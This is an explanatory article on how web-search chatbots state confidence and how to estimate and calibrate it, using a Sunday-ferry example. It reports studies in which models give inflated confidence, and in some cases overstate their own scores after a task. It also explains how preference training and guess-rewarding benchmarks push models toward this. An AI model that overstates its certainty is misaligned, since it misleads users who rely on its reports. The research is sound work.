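Agreement between two pages is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the prior odds on the Sunday ferry are even, and a page is right 80% of the time whether or not the ferry runs. A page that lists the ferry then has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The odds go from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. A second page that is equally reliable, and makes its mistakes independently, multiplies the odds by 4 again:

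$$\Pr(\text{ferry runs}) = \frac{4 \times 4}{4 \times 4 + 1} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 94\%$$

But the blog's author copied the operator's page. Since the operator's page lists the ferry, the blog lists it too, whether or not the ferry runs. The blog's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 80%. A model that counts the blog as a second source ends up 14 percentage points too confident. If it counted five pages with a single origin as five sources, it would reach 99.9%.

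Usually a chatbot can't be sure whether one page is a copy of another. If the chance of copying is $c$, the likelihood ratio for the two pages together is

$$\frac{0.8c + 0.64(1-c)}{0.2c + 0.04(1-c)}$$

At $c = 0.5$ the ratio is 6, which gives a probability of 86%. So even a suspicion of copying should remove more than half of the confidence the second page seems to add.

The local article makes the mistake more serious. Suppose it is also 80% reliable and independent of the other pages. It points to "no", so it divides the odds by 4. The evidence should then cancel out, leaving a probability of 50%, but counting the blog as a second source makes the odds $16/4 = 4$, or a probability of 80%.

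The article probably deserves more weight than the timetable because it is recent. If it is 90% reliable, it divides the odds by 9. The correct probability is then 31%, but counting the copied page as independent evidence gives 64%, which changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably".

Liu and colleagues varied the content of their passages but not the source. The arithmetic shows how large the error would be, but not how often chatbots make it.

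### Conflicts that leave no trace in the answer

If the search does return the local article, the model has both accounts in its context window and can either report the conflict or give one side's answer without mentioning the other. Liu and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving the same two models one passage that supported the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. Compared with the right passage alone, ECE rose by 31.6% for the Llama model and 35.1% for the DeepSeek one, and AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%, while average confidence stayed about the same.

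With the false passages, the models committed to one answer as firmly as before, but their confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. To a reader, the answer would sound as certain as one based on a single good page.

The test is harsh because the false passages outnumber the right one. But a model can lower its confidence if it detects that the passages disagree, even if it can't identify which side is right.

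Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, give an example in which the retrieved documents conflicted but the model still reported near-certain confidence. They suspect that the model treats words shared by the question and a passage as real support. One example can't establish that, but this error would explain why irrelevant and contradictory passages lowered confidence so little in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

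### Qualifiers lost in summary

Sometimes the source itself expresses the doubt and the summary drops it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- A claim about a stated share of patients becomes a claim about patients in general.
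- A past result ("the drug reduced pain") becomes a present fact ("the drug reduces pain").
- A description becomes a recommendation.

A chatbot could easily mislead a ferry passenger by changing the tense of a source. If a blog post reads "the 18:40 ran on Sundays when we visited in July" and the chatbot writes "the 18:40 runs on Sundays", its answer leaves out the season and the fact that the visit is over.

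In the study, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim of one of these kinds. ChatGPT-4o made such claims in 65 of its 100 summaries of those abstracts, and in 80 when the prompt explicitly asked it to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B also broadened many claims, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

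Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. (When broad claims are common, the difference in plain frequency is smaller than that.)

The researchers gave the models the texts directly, so no search was involved, and the newest models date from early 2025. They also did not check whether the broader claims were justified, and some may well have been. But a claim that covers more people or a longer period is stronger, so losing the qualifier makes the answer more certain even if no words like "probably" are involved.

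### Wrong answers that sound surer, but fewer of them

Xuan and colleagues measured how search affects confidence overall in a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The model first answered questions from memory, then with a search tool that was explained only in a prompt. The researchers also tested a version trained to find right answers with search through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. They repeated the study on mathematics problems with a tool that runs code.

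Each time, the model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that each average covered the same questions.

| Questions | Set-up | Accuracy | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | From memory | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| | Search, prompt only | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| | Search, after training | 43.1% | 94.8% |
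| HotpotQA | From memory | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| | Search, prompt only | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| | Search, after training | 27.4% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | Without running code | 63.4% | 97.1% |
| | Code, prompt only | 48.6% | 91.3% |
| | Code, after training | 77.0% | 89.0% |

On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the model's confidence in wrong answers rose from 87.9% to 94.8%. Prompting the model to search, without training it, accounts for only about a third of that rise. The rest came with the training, which rewarded accuracy without regard to confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one page, search without training accounts for about half of the rise.

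Accuracy on Natural Questions rose much more than confidence did, from 15.5% to 43.1%. This means that the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, even though wrong answers sounded surer. Using confidence in wrong answers as a rough stand-in for confidence in all answers, the gap was

$$0.879 - 0.155 = 0.724$$

from memory, and

$$0.948 - 0.431 = 0.517$$

with search after training. Xuan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.528 for the trained model, so the stand-in works well there.

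Search narrowed the average gap between the model's tone and its reliability, but wrong answers came with slightly less warning than before. Wrong answers also became less common, falling from 85 in every 100 to about 57. For most purposes the model with search is clearly the better one to ask, as long as nobody treats its confidence as a sign that a particular answer is right.

The effect may be much weaker in large models. When Xuan and colleagues repeated the test with a 72-billion-parameter model, using a prompt but no training, confidence in wrong answers rose only from 90.8% to 91.4% on Natural Questions and from 84.6% to 86.3% on HotpotQA, too little for a reader to notice.

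The small model also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. The researchers later tested the trained version on another set of short factual questions with both kinds of search. It got 34.8% of the questions right with the Wikipedia copy, with an ECE of 0.610, and 76.2% right with live web results, with an ECE of 0.213. If all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the live web. Accuracy more than doubled with better pages while confidence barely changed, which is good evidence that the model's confidence hardly reflected the quality of what it had found.

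### Why running code has the opposite effect

When the model could run code, its confidence in wrong answers fell on the mathematics problems and on two sets of harder competition problems. On one of those sets, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, that confidence fell from 96.8% without code to 91.5% with a prompt and 86.8% after training.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, although code that runs can still contain a mistake in logic. A search engine returns pages whether or not they answer the question. The researchers think the model therefore confuses finding information with finding the right answer.

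In the ferry example, the closest thing to an error message would be a booking system that won't sell a ticket for the 18:40 on Sunday. Search results give the model no such signal unless they happen to include the local article and the model gives it weight.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the questions changed along with the tool. The model also still wasn't well calibrated after training with code, with an ECE of 0.692 on the 2024 competition problems.

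### Calibration errors on hard-to-find answers

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) tested search with *BrowseComp-ZH*, a set of 289 questions whose answers are hard to find on the Chinese web. They modelled it on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard-to-find facts in English. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that search makes calibration worse, and say that this agrees with OpenAI's findings on BrowseComp.

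DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% with search, possibly because unreliable pages displaced better answers from memory. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence also fell, from about 82% to about 73%, and calibration error rose because accuracy fell further.

The other systems give little support to a general rule. Calibration error averaged about 49% for the nine search products in the test and about 67% for the fifteen models without search. The two groups contain different models, so the averages don't isolate the effect of search, but the difference is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues describe. OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and a calibration error of only 9%, so a search system can be fairly well calibrated even on questions it usually gets wrong.

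The scoring may also have inflated some of the errors. The grading instructions set confidence to 100% whenever a response stated none, so a system that left out the number would look overconfident however it worded its answer.

### Figures that overconfidence cannot explain

Kale's study would be the most useful evidence on current products, because it compares the same commercial models with and without search. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all four models, from 0.08–0.14 without search to 0.17–0.27 with it. Kale concludes that all of them became systematically overconfident.

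The numbers don't support that conclusion. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is simply its average confidence $\bar c$ minus its accuracy $a$. Since confidence cannot exceed 1,

$$\text{ECE} = \bar c - a \le 1 - a$$

For an overconfident model, the Brier score has the same maximum, $1-a$, which is the share of wrong answers. It reaches this maximum when the model states a confidence of 1 for every answer. The table compares Kale's results on the questions about fixed facts with that maximum.

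| Model with search | Accuracy | Ceiling ($1-a$) | Reported ECE | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.6% | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 0.093 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 0.132 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Every ECE and Brier score is above the ceiling, though Claude Haiku 4.5's ECE is only just above it. Either the models stated low confidence in many right answers, which is the opposite of overconfidence, or the tables contain errors. Errors seem more likely, since another table lists 131 wrong answers for GPT-5 when its accuracy implies only about 73. Search may still have made these models overconfident, but this study can't be used to show it.

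### Judging the evidence or finding the label

In one study, search seemed to make models much better at judging confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, labels many statements in its reports with the authors' level of confidence, such as "medium confidence". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it.

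More reasoning did not bring a similar gain. When the researchers let the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produce up to 384 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each guess, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. They conclude that access to the right evidence matters more than longer reasoning.

But Gemini may simply have found the labels online. The IPCC's reports are public and print each label in brackets at the end of the statement. The dataset that Lacombe and colleagues used, including the labels, is also on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes this problem in general terms and distinguishes search results that only expose a test's name or a question's context from pages that give the answer. Lacombe and colleagues discuss whether the models saw the IPCC reports in training,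 but not whether search retrieved them during the test.

There is some indirect evidence that Gemini looked up the original statements. In the same study, a smaller model trained on labelled IPCC statements reached only 53.7%, which suggests that a statement's label is hard to predict from its wording. Gemini's jump to 89.3% is about what one would expect if it usually found the original sentence. Repeating the test with the IPCC reports and the dataset blocked would show whether it did.

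A chatbot that finds "medium confidence" in a source can still help readers by repeating the label in its summary instead of dropping it. But these labels describe how sure climate scientists are of a statement, not how likely the chatbot's answer is to be right, and few web pages have similar labels.

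## Estimating how reliable an answer is

Few web pages indicate how certain their claims are, so a search chatbot has to estimate the reliability of its answers from other signals. Some come from the language model: its token probabilities, the answers it gives when asked the same question repeatedly, its own rating of an answer, and its hidden states. Others come from the pages, such as whether they support the answer, whether their information comes from separate sources, and how old they are. Researchers have studied the model's signals more, but mostly without giving the model pages to read, and some of those signals become less reliable when it has pages.

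### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(r_n \mid r_{<n}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any retrieved pages, $r_n$ is the $n$-th token of the answer, and $r_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before it. The estimate requires almost no extra computation, because the model computes these numbers anyway.

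Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a particular wording, which is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is true. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Taking the $N$-th root of the product, where $N$ is the number of tokens, removes this penalty on length and gives both answers 0.9. But the model still splits probability between "Yes, it runs" and "It does run on Sundays", although they mean the same thing.

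Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the problem, because the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 medical questions. The models typically stated 90% to 100% confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options.

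### Agreement among repeated answers

Another estimate comes from running the same question several times, with some randomness, and checking how often the answers agree. A second model can group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. In the ferry example, 14 of 20 runs produced "yes" and 6 produced "no", so $H = 0.61$. An even split would give 0.69, and full agreement would give 0.

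Generating twenty answers to see whether they agree takes about twenty times as much compute as generating one, and leaves up to 190 pairs to compare. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that the agreement score doesn't show why the answers differ, and that this check misses errors the model makes every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, where the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers well from errors that varied between samples, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54.

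A score below 0.5 means the errors looked more certain than the right answers. This can happen because self-consistent errors have full agreement by definition, but some right answers don't. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

### When every sample reads the same page

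Tan and colleagues' questions came without web pages. Search adds an easy way to produce self-consistent errors. Suppose the search returns only the ferry timetable, which is in fact three years old, and the model follows its page 98% of the time. About 98% of the repeated answers will then be "yes". At the rate of change assumed earlier, a timetable that old has only a 51% chance of still being right, so the chance that a given answer is right is

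$$0.51 \times 0.98 + 0.49 \times 0.02 \approx 0.51$$

Agreement between samples measures how reliably the model follows its page, which is the 98%. It provides no information about the 51%, and a hundred more samples would only make the estimate of the 98% more precise.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found this kind of failure in tests with retrieval. They applied seven measures based on token probabilities or agreement to two older open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered some questions correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the retrieved pages. Uncertainty should rise in such cases, but semantic entropy rose in only 29% to 55% of them, depending on the set of questions. On one set, its average fell from 4.19 to 3.41 (their version of the score uses a different scale from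 the one above).

Even irrelevant pages lowered measured uncertainty. On the same set, a measure based on token probabilities fell from 1.29 to 1.11 for Llama 2 and from 1.51 to 0.94 for Mistral. The measure rose very slightly where Llama 2 kept its original answer, so the fall seems to come from questions where an irrelevant page changed the answer. A warning would have been most useful on those questions.

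Running the whole search again with a different query is better than resampling from the same pages, since it might find the local article. A second model can also help. When one of Tan and colleagues' models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. But the second model would probably help much less if it read the same outdated timetable.

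### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model in its prompt for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BrowseConf* with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The models searched the web in many steps, then gave an answer and a score.

The confidence scores were far too high to take literally. In the 90% to 94% range, the better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, got only 53% of answers right. But answers with higher confidence were still more likely to be right. Below 70% confidence, almost no answers were right. Above 95%, accuracy was more than double the overall average (about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1).

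Ou and colleagues used this ranking in a system that retries a question when the model's confidence is below a threshold, up to ten attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the most confident answer. The inflated scores were not a problem because the researchers chose the threshold by checking accuracy on a separate set of questions. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 33.8% with one attempt to 52.1% with an average of 3.76 attempts. A majority vote among ten attempts reached only 47.5%.

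The prompt told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to report that they couldn't find one. This may have changed how they used the scale, so a chatbot that is free to abstain might produce different scores.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, from tests of three prompting methods, that the scores are useful for ranking but need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it.

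Asking a model for its confidence score after it answers is probably a better default than asking before, but a developer would need to test this on the model and questions at hand. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried both with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On trivia, the timing hardly affected calibration. On mathematics, both models did better when asked afterwards, and Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. On logic puzzles, asking afterwards improved GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.483 to 0.286 but worsened Claude's from 0.341 to 0.472.

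With smaller models, even the ranking of answers by confidence can be weak. Liu and colleagues gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. Averaged over four sets of questions, every model had an ECE above 0.4, and AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68.

### How chatbots compare with people

People are also poor judges of their own answers, so a fair assessment of chatbots needs a human comparison. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran one at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). In five studies, people and chatbots predicted football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three, they estimated their total score before and after the task.

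The table gives the averages for the sketches, out of 20.

| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches, then estimated that it had identified more than 14. In the university's news article, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Cash as saying that the models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after a task.

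The full results are more mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates improved after both trivia tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score on one of them. Chatbots had lower calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about the same in four and higher in seven. On the first set of trivia questions, people's confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while Sonnet's was 0.65.

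These chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025, and the researchers wrote the trivia questions to be hard or impossible to look up. Oppenheimer says in Bittel's article that a chatbot asked for London's population would have searched the web and been perfectly calibrated. The study didn't test this, and the experiments on search and confidence give reason to doubt that it holds in general. Cash advises users to ask a chatbot how confident it is and to distrust the answer if the number is low. This advice is consistent with Ou and colleagues' finding that low scores were much more trustworthy than high ones.

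### Reading the hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, but running it takes little compute.

Tan and colleagues compared probes with other signals. The ranges in the table cover their four models and two question sets. In the "self-check", the model is given its own answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

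| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-check | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Probes detected repeated errors best, although they did worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the last range to 0.79–0.88.

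*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers an explanation for why the stated scores are so poor even if the hidden states contain this much information. The study used three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, using only the hidden state before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state.

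Each probe corresponds to a direction in hidden-state space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes it was below 0.04 in every layer, so moving a hidden state along the accuracy direction would barely change the second probe's prediction. Since other probes might fit the data equally well, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets were about as far apart as random ones.

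The prompt also made a difference. Directions computed from high and low scores had a similarity of up to +0.26 when the prompt was for confidence only, but it fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt was for confidence and a solution together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their evidence doesn't show that reasoning caused the drop. The request for the score came first in their combined prompt, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

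They then used a technique called steering to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. They subtracted a model's average hidden state when it stated low confidence from its average when it stated high confidence on the same question. Averaging these differences over many questions gave a vector $v$, which they added to the hidden state $h$ while the model wrote its score:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

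A positive $\alpha$ raises the stated score and a negative one lowers it. The first probe set a target confidence for each question, and the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that produced it on average. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

That is a large improvement, but the method takes a lot of computation because it averages 50 generated scores per question. A chatbot could show the probe's estimate directly with much less computation. The probe also runs before there is an answer, so it estimates how hard the question is and would give the same score to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. The models had no retrieved pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether their hidden states would reflect that a timetable was out of date.

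### Turning a score into a probability

A score that ranks answers well but runs too high can be rescaled. Platt scaling does this with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

$$c' = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logit turns a probability into log odds, and $\sigma$ does the reverse. A developer fits $a$ and $b$ on answers already marked right or wrong. Values of $a$ between 0 and 1 pull confidence towards 50%, and a negative $b$ lowers it for every answer.

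This example uses the invented values $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. A stated confidence of 0.92 has log odds of $\ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 2.44$. Halving this and subtracting 1 gives 0.22, and $\sigma(0.22) \approx 0.56$. The same formula turns 0.99 into 0.79 and 0.70 into 0.36.

As long as $a$ is positive, rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Rescaling can correct scores that are too high overall, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have a score of 0.92.

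The formula's shape can also be a limitation. Ou and colleagues found almost no right answers below 70% confidence, so a formula that gives 36% at that point would still be far too high. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises, but with few marked answers it can easily fit chance variation.

Both methods assume that answers with a given score are right as often on new questions as they were on the marked ones. Suppose a chatbot states 92% confidence both for museum opening hours, where it is right 94% of the time, and for ferry timetables that conflict with recent news, where it is right 50% of the time. A rescaling fitted on equal numbers of each would turn 92% into 72%, which is 22 points too low for the museum hours and 22 points too high for the ferry timetables.

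Kale's results suggest that real differences can be large. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events in the Marathi news. When the models gave confidence scores after answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.077 on ordinary English trivia and 0.255 on the local questions, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.194 to 0.287. Translating the trivia into Marathi changed ECE by no more than about 0.05, so language was probably not the main cause. Kale notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

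If most of Claude's error was overconfidence, a correction fitted on the trivia questions would be much too small for the local ones. AUROC was also lower on the local questions, at 0.62 instead of 0.70, and rescaling the confidence scores can't raise it. A question about one operator's Sunday ferry is at least as local as those questions.

### Signals from the pages

None of the model's signals directly measures the quality of the retrieved pages, but Xuan and colleagues suspect that noise and ambiguity in those pages make models with web search overconfident. A search system can also examine the pages themselves.

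One check is whether a page entails the claim, meaning that a reader who accepted the page would have to accept the claim too. A separate model takes the page and the claim and returns a score from 0 to 1. Soudani and colleagues used such scores to adjust a measure of uncertainty $U$:

$$U' = (1.20 - 0.05\,e - 0.05\,s_0 - 0.90\,s_1)\,U$$

Here $e$ is how well the model's answers with and without the pages agree. The term $s_0$ is how well the pages support the answer the model gives without them, and $s_1$ is how well they support the answer it gives with them. The multiplier is 0.20 if all three terms are 1 and 1.20 if all three are 0, so full agreement and support leave a sixth as much uncertainty as none.

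With MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, the adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on one set of questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on another and from 0.64 to 0.72 on a third. These are clear gains from a check that takes fairly little compute. But the method assumes that the pages are true and don't contradict each other. If the system checks "yes" only against the ferry timetable, the multiplier falls to between 0.2 and 0.3, and the answer looks very reliable even if the timetable is years old.

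Other signals can catch some of these cases. One is the number of sources that agree, excluding copies. Shared wording, links and credits can help the system recognise copies, but it will miss some. Another signal is the age of the information, counted from when someone last confirmed the fact, which may be long before the page's latest update. A missing date is also a reason for doubt.

Finally, the system can check whether the pages meet the definition of sufficiency in *Sufficient Context*, which also rules out contradictions. This requires another call to a model, which can make mistakes.

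A developer can combine all these signals by extending Platt scaling to give each signal its own weight, instead of using the stated score alone. Fitting the weights requires answers marked as correct or incorrect, including some based on outdated, copied or conflicting pages. If every page in the set is accurate, entailment will get too much weight, because any answer that a page entails will be correct.

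### A separate estimate for each claim

Most of these tests used questions with short answers, but a search chatbot's answer often contains a dozen claims. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If an answer makes ten claims that are each 95% likely to be correct, and their errors may not be independent, the chance that all ten are correct can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the errors always occur together, as they might if all ten claims came from one bad page, and 50% if no two errors ever occur together.

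A single score of 60% would be accurate for the whole answer, but it wouldn't help a reader who needs only one of the claims. It also doesn't distinguish an answer with ten slightly doubtful claims from one with nine certain claims and one very doubtful claim. Scoring each claim separately avoids both problems.

Checking an answer claim by claim adds work, since twelve claims and three pages require 36 entailment checks. Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. If the chatbot writes "In summer there is an 18:40, which also runs on Sundays", a careless split produces the claim "The 18:40 runs on Sundays". This leaves out the restriction to summer, so the check tests something the chatbot didn't write.

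### Estimating the ferry answer

The passenger's question depends on the claim "The 18:40 runs this Sunday". Based on the model's repeated answers, the claim has an estimated 70% chance of being true. Two of the three pages entail it and one contradicts it, so a simple count of pages gives 67%.

Checking where the pages came from removes the blog, leaving one source on each side. The dates favour the local article because it is recent, while the timetable could be from any year. The pages are also insufficient because they contradict each other. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, 80% for the timetable and 90% for the article, the probability that the ferry runs is about 31%. A real system would have to learn these reliabilities by checking many old timetables and news reports.

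Two other claims are much more certain. The operator's timetable lists an 18:40 sailing on Sundays, and a local paper reports that the operator has suspended its winter sailings. The chatbot can confirm both by rereading the pages, so each could get an estimate near 99%. A single score for all three claims together would be about 31%, and the passenger couldn't tell from it that the two facts worth raising in a call to the operator are nearly certain.

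## How training sets the tone and how it can reward calibrated confidence

Training can raise or lower the confidence a model states, whereas rescaling a score or reading it from hidden states leaves the model unchanged. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding some answers more than others. The usual rewards give no credit for an accurate tone, and some favour a confident one. Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately has greatly reduced calibration error in tests on small models.

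### How preference training favours assured answers

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\bigl(r(A) - r(B)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that Platt scaling uses to turn log odds into a probability. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

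If raters tend to prefer confident answers, those answers score higher whether or not they are right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model inherits this bias, and training passes it on to the chatbot. The paper adds that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading. It cites earlier work for the raters' preference but doesn't measure its strength.

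Even a mild preference could be enough, because training applies it many times. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate one small step of reinforcement learning as

$$\pi'(z \mid x) \propto \pi(z \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(z;x)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities of response $z$ to question $x$ before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose raters choose "Yes, it runs" over "It probably runs" 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\eta = 0.5$, each step multiplies the odds of the flat wording by about 1.22. If the two wordings start out equally likely, twenty steps bring the odds to about 58 to 1. The chatbot would use the flat wording 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the hedge. In practice developers often penalise drift from the starting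 model, which would stop the process earlier.

Raters who can check an answer should counteract the bias toward confident answers, since someone who has read the local article would mark down a flat "yes". The bias is therefore probably strongest on questions that raters can't easily check, such as whether a particular ferry runs on a particular Sunday.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

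A second explanation concerns the tests that developers use to compare models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false answers arise in two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text. If it can't distinguish false statements from true ones, it will produce some false ones as a matter of statistics. For example, nothing about a sailing time of 18:40 makes it more plausible than 18:50.

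In the second stage, grading lets the false answers persist. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is never worse on average. Models optimised for such tests therefore learn to guess, as students do in an exam without negative marking.

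Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. A penalty for wrong answers would do this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering pays on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the examiner sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $c = t/(1-t)$, answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the reliabilities assumed earlier for the timetable and the article, "No, it doesn't run" has a 69% chance of being right. At a threshold of 50%, this answer earns $0.69 - 0.31 = 0.38$ points on average. At 75%, it loses $3 \times 0.31 - 0.69 = 0.24$ points on average, so the model should abstain.

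The argument about incentives is sound, but one limit of the remedy is that the penalty only affects whether the model answers. At a threshold of 75%, a flat "no" earns the same points whether the model was 76% or 99% sure, so the scoring gives the model no reason to hedge more when it is less sure.

Someone also has to choose the threshold, which should depend on how much harm an error would do. A passenger who could be stranded by a wrong answer needs a higher threshold than someone settling a pub quiz.

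A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones also can't abstain on just the questions it would get wrong. As in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, it would have to withhold many right answers to avoid most of the wrong ones. A developer might reasonably decide that users would rather get the wrong answers than lose so many right ones.

### What happens when only correctness counts

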